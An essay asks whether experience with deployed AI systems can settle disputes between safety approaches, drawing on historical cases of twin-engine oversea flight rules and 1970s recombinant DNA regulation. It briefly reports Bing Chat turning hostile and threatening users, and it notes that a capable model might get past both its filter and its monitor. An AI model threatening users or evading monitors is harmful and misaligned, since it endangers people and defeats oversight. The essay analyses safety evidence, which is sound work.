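# Whether experience with deployed AI systems settles disputes between safety approaches

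## The disputes, and how experience could settle them

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether caused by a system's users or by the system's own conduct. The researchers, companies and officials working on it disagree on strategy. Many of them hope that deployment experience, meaning what people learn from running a system on real tasks inside a company or in public, will show which safety approach works. But people can draw opposite lessons from the same event. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI called the release of its chatbot ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" for many in the field, after the inkblots in which each viewer sees something different.

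OpenAI attributes the dispute to different assumptions about how AI progresses. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to arrive suddenly, when systems that had solved only toy problems became systems that change the world. On that assumption, developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now regards AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, studying the current system is the best available way to learn about the next one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls the resulting practice iterative deployment, in which a developer releases successively stronger systems and uses what happens to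 make the next one safer.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts this practice for present systems, given proper precautions, but disputes the assumption. He argues that progress can look smooth and still include what he calls phase changes, models at which the old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible cases so far. The growth in capability that makes a failure dangerous may also break the safeguard against it, so both could well happen at the same time. He therefore thinks iteration is good only if developers also use it to find out when to stop.

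Zvi also disputes OpenAI's inkblot story. He argues that ChatGPT's main effects were a surge in the use of language models and spending on them, more capital for OpenAI, and OpenAI's shift to being a product company. People can welcome or regret these effects without having a view on whether progress is continuous. The criticism weakens OpenAI's explanation for why people drew opposite lessons from the same launch, but not the observation that they did.

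### Five approaches

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems and learning from their use. Its advocates expect failures to appear while they are still small enough to fix. OpenAI sees limits to this approach because it foresees models whose risks outweigh their benefits. It expects to test such models in secure settings before deciding what to do with them.

Withholding or pausing means keeping a system in the laboratory, or not building it at all. People who favour this expect the worst failures to give little warning, so a clean record reassures them little. Zvi argues that AI is improving exponentially, and that anyone who waits for visible effects before responding will respond too late. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that safety work should concentrate on the cases where iteration fails. A release also affects other developers, who can copy the model's abilities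 or feel pressure to release their own models.

A third camp relies on training to achieve alignment, which means that an AI system's aims and conduct are those its developers intended. The word also refers to research toward that goal. Developers teach a model to hold certain values, follow instructions, handle conflicting instructions from different sources, and resist attempts to trick it. This camp is betting that good conduct learned in training will persist in situations the training did not include. OpenAI is hopeful that greater intelligence will itself help with alignment, but calls this unproven and warns against assuming that current training methods produce alignment by default.

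Filtering targets misuse, meaning harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. Developers screen requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse after release, and cut off offenders. This helps most if bad users are the main source of danger. Zvi doubts that misuse will prove a useful category, because much of what people want from AI is ordinary use with bad side effects, which no filter for malice would catch.

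Containment limits what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever its aims. A developer can run the system in a closed environment, open it only to trusted users, or publish the tools it makes while keeping the system private. If these limits hold, what the system would do without them matters less. Developers will face commercial pressure to loosen them, because a system that needs human approval for each step is worth less than one that doesn't, and customers will want the restriction removed.

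No large developer uses only one of these approaches. OpenAI layers them, following the example of aviation and nuclear power, so that several defences would have to fail before an accident happened. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the approaches hard to compare.

### Trial and error before AI

The argument over releasing and withholding is older than AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that life usually gets safer because people take risks. He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them, with resilience, in which many people take small risks, some are harmed, and society learns how to recover.

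In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) sets out Wildavsky's reasoning in three parts. First, nobody can be certain of a technology's effects beforehand. Second, safety and harm come from the same acts and objects, so banning the harm also gives up safety that nobody has discovered yet. Third, a system stays stable only if its parts are free to take risks and sometimes fail. On this reasoning, regulators should stop demanding no harm, which Wildavsky mocked as "trial without error", and ask for net benefit instead. He preferred anticipation only where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it, though he granted that society should sometimes act in advance against large-scale harm.

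Short thought Wildavsky went too far in inferring from rising safety that the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Scientists discovered many hazards through deliberate study and careful monitoring, and governments more active than Wildavsky wanted deserve some of the credit for better health. Trial and error also raises a question of fairness, because the people who suffer from an error are often not the people who gain from the trial. For AI, the point about monitoring seems more important than the one about fairness, because nobody can learn from a trial that goes unrecorded.

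David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people could still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a technology's effects become evident only as developers deploy and scale it and people build their economic and social lives around it, and that same process makes it hard to change.

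Collingridge wanted decisions that people can correct, though readers sometimes take the Collingridge dilemma as a case for prohibition. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, among them keeping alternative technologies available, choosing designs that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment; a system of many small units leaves more options than dependence on a few very large ones. He and Wildavsky are closer than the usual pairing suggests, since both favor small trials, but they differ over whether a trial stays small. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off in its first month, but it could not have reversed the investment that the launch prompted. With open weights, where a developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, the developer cannot even switch the model off.

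### Five conditions

Experience can settle a dispute between safety approaches when the relevant events happen often, the rival approaches predict different events, observers can attribute the outcome to an approach, the finding also holds for the next system, and the people in the dispute accept it.

Frequency is the simplest of these. A commuter who tries two routes to work knows within a month which is faster, but a household that compares two smoke alarms by waiting for a fire may wait decades. A small number of trials without a failure proves very little. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986, and that this good record made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings. If each launch carried the same independent risk, nine successes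 are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance of disaster as high as 28 per cent per launch. A thousand successes would lower that bound to about 0.3 per cent.

Rival predictions have to differ, or the events will favour neither side. Two gardeners look at a wilting tomato plant, and one blames too little water, the other too much. The drooping leaves fit both diagnoses; a finger in the soil would tell them apart. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, and the rule for using it is short:

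odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that advocates of releasing ChatGPT gave a 99 per cent chance that its first year would pass without catastrophe, and that advocates of withholding it, who fear later systems more, gave 95 per cent. A year without catastrophe is then about 1.04 times as likely on the first view as on the second (0.99/0.95), so an onlooker who began at even odds between the two views should end that year at 51 per cent for release. Both camps can truthfully say that events matched their expectations, since both thought a quiet year very likely.

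After a month without incidents, a company that trains, filters and contains the same model can't tell which of these measures helped, or whether the month would have been uneventful without them. Failures are more informative, because an investigator can often trace which safeguard failed. Even then, the safeguards may not be independent. Wildavsky's defence of backup systems, as Short notes, assumed that the failure of a part does not cause its backup to fail, but a model clever enough to get past its filter may also be able to get past its monitor.

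Most of the argument between OpenAI and Zvi is about transfer, meaning whether a finding about one system holds for its successor. They are closer on this than their tone suggests, since OpenAI writes that insights from earlier models and other training methods are useful but not definitive for future ones.

People can look at the same evidence and each see support for their own side. Scholars can do this too, sometimes with reason. In *Trial Without Error*, in a letter dated 1 April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) asked whether the breakdown had refuted his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all. He answered that it had not, because accidents suggest that risk is part of life. He had a fair point, as his thesis covered attitudes to risk in almost every field and energy was only part of it. Still, a single event can do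 little to refute a thesis that broad. It helps if disputants name a crux beforehand, a question whose answer would change their view of the larger matter.

### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

Legislators face the same problem when they decide how much evidence a binding rule needs. In 2024 California debated SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. During that debate, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should rest on risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

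Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence can prevent people from collecting it. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them, so the lessons stayed inside the company. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on a food ingredient does, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it, as a nutrition label does. They concede that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is the reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 of these, including registration of the most advanced models, reports on use after release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

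Critics also bring up motive. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 article had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. Readers should know about those affiliations, though they do not make the argument wrong.

The two groups agree on a good deal. Bommasani and colleagues also ask for transparency, monitoring after release and reports of adverse events. They propose a blueprint that would pair possible findings with policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about what will happen could still agree on how to respond. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to impose legal requirements now or later. Bommasani's group objects that no solid evidence supports the computing-power thresholds that decide which models a law covers, and wants more rigorous study first. Casper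 and colleagues say that a badly placed threshold in a process rule means some unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call practically negligible. They offer little support for this claim, but a reporting duty is at least easy to repeal, which is the kind of policy Collingridge favored.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a study of what the state should do, and Rishi Bommasani was one of its two lead writers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count as evidence not just observed harm but also historical comparisons, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They point out that we can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The comparison somewhat overstates how predictable AI's harms are, because physicists had a well-tested theory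 of the bomb, while the same writers describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

Their history of the internet is a better guide. Its designers set the early protocols for a small community that trusted its members, and researchers warned about security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm, meaning only to count machines, and it compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected computers within a day. Experience had settled the factual question, but the weaknesses remained because too much already depended on the design to change it easily.

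### Who holds the data

The companies that run AI systems are the first to get most of the evidence from deployment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists what only these companies have: logs of how models respond to users, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods they use to adjust models' behaviour, and internal measures of performance. Outsiders have incident databases, collections of chat records that are old or heavily aggregated, and what they can find by testing public models. Even the companies do not see everything. When another business builds a product on a model, many of the safeguards in the developer's own app may be missing, and there is little published research on how widely or how well such businesses replace them.

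Researchers inside the companies also publish little on the subject. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers and 6 per cent of the university papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial use. They used an AI model to sort the papers and searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so the percentages are approximate, and they exclude unpublished work.

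This arrangement weakens several of the five conditions. An outsider with an incident database can count failures but not successful uses, so they cannot calculate a failure rate. A company can calculate the rate, but its rivals and critics have to trust a figure from a business that is selling the product.

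## Twin-engine airliners over oceans

Regulators, airlines and pilots once argued about how many engines an airliner needs to cross an ocean, until a count of engine failures that all of them could check largely settled the argument. An American rule from 1953 kept airliners with fewer than four engines within an hour's flight of a suitable airport, which suited the piston engines of the day. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a history of the rules, reports that in 1952 such an engine failed about once every 4,000 hours. A fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, could expect to lose two engines on the same aircraft about once in 16 years. More powerful piston engines also failed more often, so having spares was not the only reason four modest engines were safer than two large ones.

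Jet engines were far more reliable, and they did not become less reliable as they got bigger. In the mid-1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, freed three-engine jets from the limit but kept it for twins. By 1980 Boeing was developing the 767, a twin with the range to cross the Atlantic, and it asked the FAA to reconsider.

### Four engines or two good ones

Lynn Helms, who soon became head of the FAA, said it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twins fly long routes over water. He worried mainly about the aircraft's other systems. A twin that loses an engine has to fly lower, where ice forms, and the remaining engine must keep the aircraft up while powering the electrics, the hydraulics and the de-icing. A representative of British pilots had a more basic objection. After one engine failure a twin is a single-engine aircraft, and nobody allowed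 single-engine passenger flights even over land, so he did not think statistics could overcome "the philosophic argument". McDonnell Douglas, which built twins but none with long range, called the proposal a "totally new risk".

Boeing's Dick Taylor answered that a third or fourth engine helps only when two engines fail on the same flight for unrelated reasons. Extra engines would not have helped the Air Canada 767 that ran out of fuel in mid-air in July 1983, after a unit conversion error left it with half the fuel it needed. Its captain glided it to a disused air base. To meet Helms's objection, Taylor proposed back-up sources of electrical and hydraulic power, and cargo-hold fire suppression that would last a whole diversion. Helms reportedly changed his mind before he left office in January 1984. The better design persuaded him before American airlines had any record of such flights.

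By then the international pilots' federation had adopted a policy much like Boeing's, except that it wanted the same standards to apply to aircraft with three or four engines. The remaining dispute was over how reliable a twin had to be and how to demonstrate that reliability.

### Counting shutdowns

The FAA responded with a set of rules known as ETOPS, for extended operations. It circulated a draft in July 1984, a TWA 767 flew the first passenger service under the draft from Boston to Paris in February 1985, and the FAA issued the final text that June. An approved twin could now fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, calculated at one-engine speed in still air (FAA 1985). To qualify, a combination of airframe and engine could have no more than 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. In December 1988 the FAA raised the limit to 180 minutes for combinations that stayed at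 or below 0.02. According to a later summary in FAA (2003), approval for 120 minutes normally required 250,000 engine-hours of reliable service in the world fleet, and approval for 180 minutes at least a year of reliable flying at 120 minutes.

Regulators chose a limit of 0.05 because they calculated that the risk of two unrelated shutdowns was acceptably low at that rate. Boeing's figures also indicated that existing engines could meet the limit, so this was not a blind test. But everyone knew the limit before the first flight, and an aircraft had to keep meeting it.

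The arithmetic for the stricter limit is short. On a seven-hour flight two engines run for 14 engine-hours, so at 0.02 per 1,000 hours the chance that one of them shuts down is about 2.8 in 10,000. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is 6 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives the chance of losing both:

0.00028 × 0.00006 ≈ 0.000000017, or 1.7 in 100 million flights

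This estimate is somewhat too high, since most shutdowns would happen less than three hours from an airport. The same calculation for the 1985 limits, with a two-hour diversion, gives 7 in 100 million. The FAA therefore allowed a longer diversion in 1988 but required the calculated risk to be about a quarter of what it was under the 1985 limits.

Crashes would be too rare to check that result against. In 1990 airlines were making just over 4,000 extended flights a month with 767s. At 1.7 double failures per 100 million flights, they would expect one in roughly 1,200 years. Regulators instead measured the rate of single shutdowns, which are common enough to count, and calculated the rate of double failures from it. A fleet exactly at the 0.05 limit would have about a dozen single shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours.

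The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, which is often untrue. Both engines burn the same fuel and fly through the same weather, and the same mechanics may service them. If one shutdown in a hundred (an invented figure) had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the chance of losing both would be 2.8 in a million, more than 160 times the figure above. Making each engine more reliable would do little to reduce that chance unless the shared causes also became rarer.

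Some engine failures did have shared causes. In August 1983, both engines of a United 767 began to overheat as it descended through thunderstorms, and the crew had to shut them down and restart them. During the first months of ETOPS, maintenance mistakes caused oil shortages that forced three shutdowns. In one case, mechanics had not tightened a part on a gearbox. A mechanic who makes that mistake on one engine can easily repeat it on the other. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) therefore restricts "dual maintenance", the practice of doing the same work on both engines in one visit.

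DeSantis writes that no ETOPS flight has been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address. He excludes a British Airways 777 that came down just short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008, because it was landing when ice in the fuel system cut the thrust of both engines. The exclusion is fair by the letter of the rules, but the ice was still a shared cause, and a low shutdown rate gave no protection against it. Adding engines does not reliably prevent such failures either. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Indonesia. John Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues more generally that the way regulators reason about redundancy leads them to predict imperfectly what back-ups do in practice.

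### Why the argument ended

The early record was mixed. An FAA official admitted to being "a little surprised" by the number of engine problems in the first six months. But investigators could find the causes, such as the loose part on the gearbox, and manufacturers could tell airlines what to inspect. From September 1985 to May 1987, none of the 767's Pratt & Whitney engines shut down on the extended part of a flight. In January 1988, three 767s diverted within four days, two of them on extended flights. Because its limit was stated as a rate, the FAA could judge such a cluster as part of the overall record.

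The FAA was less open than the outcome suggests. In 1987, reviewers it had commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised the agency for never stating clearly how it assessed the risk. They also pointed out that headwinds could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by a fifth or more, while the fire suppression was designed for little more than 120 minutes. The pilots' union asked for the report, and the FAA resisted for a year before releasing it.

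Even so, the parties came to accept the results. By late 1991 American carriers were crossing the Atlantic more often with twins than with three- or four-engine aircraft, and Defense Daily later put the fleet's shutdown rate at about 0.01, half the limit. Airlines also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns. At an industry seminar in 1991, they estimated that a shutdown cost $850,000 on average, more than a typical aircraft's annual profit. United began using the ETOPS maintenance methods on its four-engine 747s, which the rules did not cover, and shutdowns fell there too. In 2007 the FAA extended many of the requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines, as the pilots' federation had wanted in 1983.

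The twins with this record also had extra generators, better fire suppression and closer maintenance, so the record does not show that two reliable engines alone would have been enough. Critics such as Helms deserve some of the credit for those measures. Experience showed that a compromise worked, though neither side had held that position at the start.

### An aircraft without a record

Boeing's next long-range aircraft, the 777, also had two engines. Under the 1988 rules, airlines would have had to wait about two years before using its full range, while a rival with three or four engines could cross the Pacific as soon as it was delivered. Boeing therefore asked for 180-minute approval from the first day of service. Richard Livingston, who chaired an airline passengers' association, objected that "no amount of testing can take the place of real life". Precedent supported him, since two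 engine manufacturers had already proposed early approval and both engines had disappointed the FAA, one of them even though its shutdown rate was very low at first.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out what Boeing could offer in place of a service record. Boeing had to design the 777 to prevent engine shutdowns, whereas the ordinary rules required only that an aircraft survive one. It had to remove the known causes of shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft and prove by testing that the remedies worked. Failures during testing had to be no worse in number or kind than those expected of twins already approved for 180 minutes, and Boeing had to fix every relevant problem before approval. The programme included 3,000 cycles on a test engine and 1,000 flights that imitated airline service. The FAA's reason for requiring 3,000 cycles was that 99 per cent of the problems that caused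 shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared within that number.

That percentage describes older engines, so using it for the 777 assumes that reliability carries over from one design to the next. One critic told the FAA that no completely new combination of aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough for 180 minutes when it entered service. The FAA responded with the example of the Airbus A320. Four months after that aircraft's debut, its engines had a shutdown rate of 0.14 per 1,000 hours, seven times the limit, and they met the limit only after 16 months. But they had shut down just twice in two years, and a single shutdown raises the rate sharply when a fleet has flown few hours. The FAA said the data "clearly" indicated that the engines had been reliable all along. It may well have been right, but two shutdowns are little evidence for so firm a conclusion.

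The same critic wanted to keep a numerical limit on shutdowns. The FAA refused because it agreed that no test programme could measure so low a rate with confidence. Boeing's test aircraft had flown about 3,000 hours by 1995, and even with no shutdowns, that record would have been compatible with a rate about 25 times the limit. A numerical limit had done much to settle the first dispute, but in the second a board of FAA officials judged each failure and its remedy instead.

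European regulators, working together as the Joint Aviation Authorities, wanted experience in service first. The journalist Guy Norris reported in 1995 that they would allow no more than 120 minutes at entry into service, and would require 50,000 engine-hours before granting 180 to the version with General Electric engines. DeSantis gives 20,000 hours for the other two engines, which derived from existing models. The FAA argued that there was no usable way to separate derived engines from new ones, because every engine since the first turbines was in some sense derived from earlier ones and the industry had never agreed on a standard for telling them apart. It granted the full 180 minutes in May 1995. United Airlines began service in June but kept to 120 minutes for the first few months to satisfy its pilots.

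The 777 performed well in service. In 2003 one flew for 177 minutes over the Pacific on a single engine and landed safely in Hawaii. But this success is weak evidence about which regulator was right, since both expected the aircraft to be safe and differed over how much proof to demand first. European caution also meant a fairly short delay, since ten twin-engine aircraft flying 2,500 hours a year each would accumulate 50,000 engine-hours in a year.

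The later Boeing 787 is more informative. During the 777 debate, a critic had warned that past lessons are little help with technology that has no track record, and the FAA had replied that some general lessons would still apply. The 787 was the first Boeing airliner to use large lithium-ion batteries, and the FAA wrote special conditions for them in 2007. In January 2013, about 16 months after the aircraft entered service, batteries failed on two 787s within nine days. One had flown only 169 hours. Regulators grounded all fifty 787s then in service. Nobody died and the engines were not at fault, but the failures involved new technology, the weak point the critic had identified nearly two decades earlier.

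### Downer and the 737 MAX

Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2023) that past experience transfers so well in aviation, when it does, because airliner designs change slowly. Every test and model simplifies the world, and engineers have to judge which simplifications matter. Some of those judgements will be wrong in ways that no further test reveals, so on his account tests cannot establish that an airliner is as reliable as we need it to be. Yet airliners do reach that standard, because large fleets fly nearly the same machine for decades, investigators trace the rare failures, and engineers correct them in a successor that differs little. Knowledge of an airliner's reliability therefore comes mainly from service, and it weakens as the design moves away from what has already flown.

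In 1994 the FAA had been more confident in testing. It held that most components that fell short in service did so because of basic design or manufacturing faults, which thorough testing could have caught, and that random failures mattered little. DeSantis, who admires the 777 programme, defends its tests by arguing that manufacturers had put new engines into service many times and so knew what to simulate. That defence relies on the history Downer emphasises, so it would not help a manufacturer whose product had few predecessors.

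The Boeing 737 MAX is a hard case for both views. Its design descended from an aircraft in service since 1968, so on Downer's argument a great deal of what was learned from earlier 737s should have applied to it. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward, which altered the handling, and had added software to compensate. On both flights the software acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

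A defender of Downer can say that the new software failed because it was the part without a service history. This seems correct, but it is easy to say after a crash. If a change counts as large whenever it proves fatal, no crash could count against the argument. The argument needs a way to measure, before the aircraft flies, how much its design has changed. The FAA said the industry had never agreed on such a standard.

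In January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats an error so simple and preventable as an anomaly with "ominous implications". The fault lay in the panel's assembly, not its design. Boeing's earlier 737s earned their safety record under particular manufacturing and inspection practices, and a regulator who relies on that record for a new aircraft assumes that the factory still follows them.

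## Recombinant DNA research after 1975

Aviation regulators could count engine shutdowns, but the biologists who argued in the 1970s about recombinant DNA, a technique for moving genes from one species into another, had nothing similar to count, because the accident some of them feared had never happened. Yet within a decade most of them had stopped treating ordinary gene splicing as a special danger. Years of uneventful work helped persuade them, as did stronger evidence from experiments that tested whether the feared accident could happen.

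Talbot explained how researchers recombine DNA in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). A bacterium can carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides its main chromosome. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, cuts up the DNA of a fly, a frog or a person in the same way, and mixes the two. Some plasmids close again with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The researcher returns them to bacteria, which copy them as they divide. The product is still almost entirely a bacterium, since the foreign DNA makes up less than a thousandth of the total.

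### The pause and the rules

The controversy began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that a virus able to make human cells look like tumour cells should not go into a gut bacterium. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that step, and nobody carried it out.

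By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The group also proposed an international meeting, which about 150 scientists attended in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

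Three approaches competed at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. James Watson, who had helped to launch the pause, now wanted to end it without categorical restrictions, which would have left most of the work to ordinary laboratory care. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Her question was fair, because the experiments most likely to provide new evidence were the ones that had been deferred. The majority preferred to resume most work under containment matched to its estimated danger. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement.

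The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this compromise into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, the standard of a hospital's microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. They also set three levels of biological containment, an idea that the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner had championed at Asilomar. At the lowest level, researchers used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. At the higher levels, they used versions of K-12 weakened further, for example by making the bacteria depend on nutrients scarce in nature. The guidelines specified the physical and biological levels required for each type of experiment and banned a few types outright.

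### Years without an accident

A little over three years after Berg's letter appeared, a statement drafted for its signatories reported that more than 250 investigations had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. According to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of altered bacterial lines by 1983 without demonstrating any actual hazard.

This record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if every harm appeared immediately, finding none in 250 investigations would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates of harm above about 1.2 per cent, and a cancer might take decades to appear. Millions of altered lines are much stronger evidence against a common danger, but the rules kept the most worrying experiments out of that total. The Scientist reports that the ban on cloning cancer genes from viruses lasted until 1979, so Janet Mertz, a student in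 Berg's laboratory, never put the hybrid DNA she made in 1972 into *E. coli*. The record also can't show whether containment was necessary, because people who thought gene splicing harmless and people who thought it dangerous but trusted the precautions both expected no accidents.

An earlier accident was more informative than the absence of illness in the laboratories, which might only mean that nothing had escaped. Manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and in the early 1960s researchers found that some batches contained the monkey virus SV40. Millions of people had been exposed to it. At a meeting in 1973, virologists reviewed the available data and found no change in the rate or type of cancer among them, though a fuller search was still to come. But the vaccine contained the natural virus, so these data could not show what a gut bacterium carrying its genes would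 do.

Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, thinks nobody should judge the Asilomar decision by the later absence of accidents. He is right, because the participants could not have known how things would turn out. The absence of accidents is still evidence about whether the danger was real, though weaker evidence than a test that could have revealed the danger.

### Testing the fear

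In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of K-12. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease. A bacterium has to survive and establish itself in the body before it can start an epidemic. After half a century in laboratories K-12 was bad at both, and one extra gene was unlikely to make up for that.

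Much of this reasoning had been available at Asilomar. Two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, had presented experiments there suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group's report had contained calculations similar to those that later persuaded people at Falmouth, but the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb them. Anderson also asked the panel that proposed the strictest rules which of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience of this. The change of opinion in 1977 therefore came partly from new evidence and largely from consulting people who knew about infection.

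Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH ran the most direct test. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12. Mice are polyoma's natural hosts, so the feared accident had a good chance of happening in the experiment without the use of a human virus.

*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), a study on which Rowe and Martin also worked, established that polyoma DNA could infect mice. If it could not, a negative result would have meant little. When injected on its own, the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the complete virus at causing infection, but a billionth of a gram or less was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate a thousand times that amount did not become infected.

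The same group then gave mice, by mouth or by injection, weakened K-12 bacteria carrying the complete set of polyoma genes in a plasmid. None of the mice became infected. Injecting the purified plasmid did not infect mice either. The viral DNA was apparently less infectious when spliced into a plasmid than on its own.

European scientists ran a similar test through the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading researchers. They exposed cultured mouse cells to several spliced molecules containing polyoma DNA. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that none was as infectious as polyoma DNA itself and most were much less so. The test took two years, partly because it needed approval from a British advisory committee and help from the microbiological research establishment at Porton Down.

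These experiments were much stronger evidence than the quiet years, because some of the mice should have become infected if bacteria could readily deliver a working tumour virus. The mice stayed healthy, as expected if bacteria could not. The researchers could also repeat the exposure as often as they liked instead of waiting for an accident.

The results still applied only to the route of infection that the researchers had tested. The viral genes themselves remained potentially harmful. *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments* reported that polyoma DNA grown in a weakened strain of *E. coli* efficiently transformed rat cells in culture, giving them some properties of tumour cells. The mice were protected because the bacteria failed to deliver the DNA in a working form. Critics had also raised dangers unrelated to viruses. In testimony printed in the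 U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), they worried that bacteria engineered to make insulin might go on making it in people's guts. The polyoma experiments did not address this concern, but the evidence that K-12 could not settle in the gut did, though only for that strain.

### What the critics got right

In December 1978, the NIH substantially relaxed its rules, lowering the containment required for most experiments and exempting some classes of experiment. It revised the rules about every three months until 1982, mostly to relax them further. The usual account is that scientists became less cautious as they learned more.

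Two historians have challenged that account. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright compares American and British policy from 1972 to 1982. She describes a struggle among scientists, corporations and other interests, and rejects the idea that policy simply followed the facts. Both she and Sheldon Krimsky, whose *Genetic Alchemy* appeared in 1982, argue that the debate narrowed to laboratory safety and that competition and politics helped to end it.

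The record supports them on the agenda. Berg chose who was invited to Asilomar, and nearly all were molecular biologists. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of ecologists. The meeting never formally discussed the letter from Science for the People. But the narrow membership did not clearly lead to lax rules. If Berg had invited more experts on epidemics, such as Anderson, the restrictions on K-12 might well have been lighter from the start.

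There is also good evidence that competition played a role. In February 1976, before they had any results from their own test, EMBO's advisers treated the American draft as the strictest rules that could be necessary. They hoped that testing would reduce the restrictions as well as identify real risks. In 1977 French authorities approved an experiment with viral DNA at P3 that American laboratories could do only at P4. That December John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, pressed the NIH to reconsider its rules, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing work that America still barred. A month later, virologists at a workshop organised by Rowe, Martin and Tooze in Ascot, England, recommended much lighter containment for most viral DNA. Britain's own advisory committee, which included laboratory workers and members of the public, received no official invitation.

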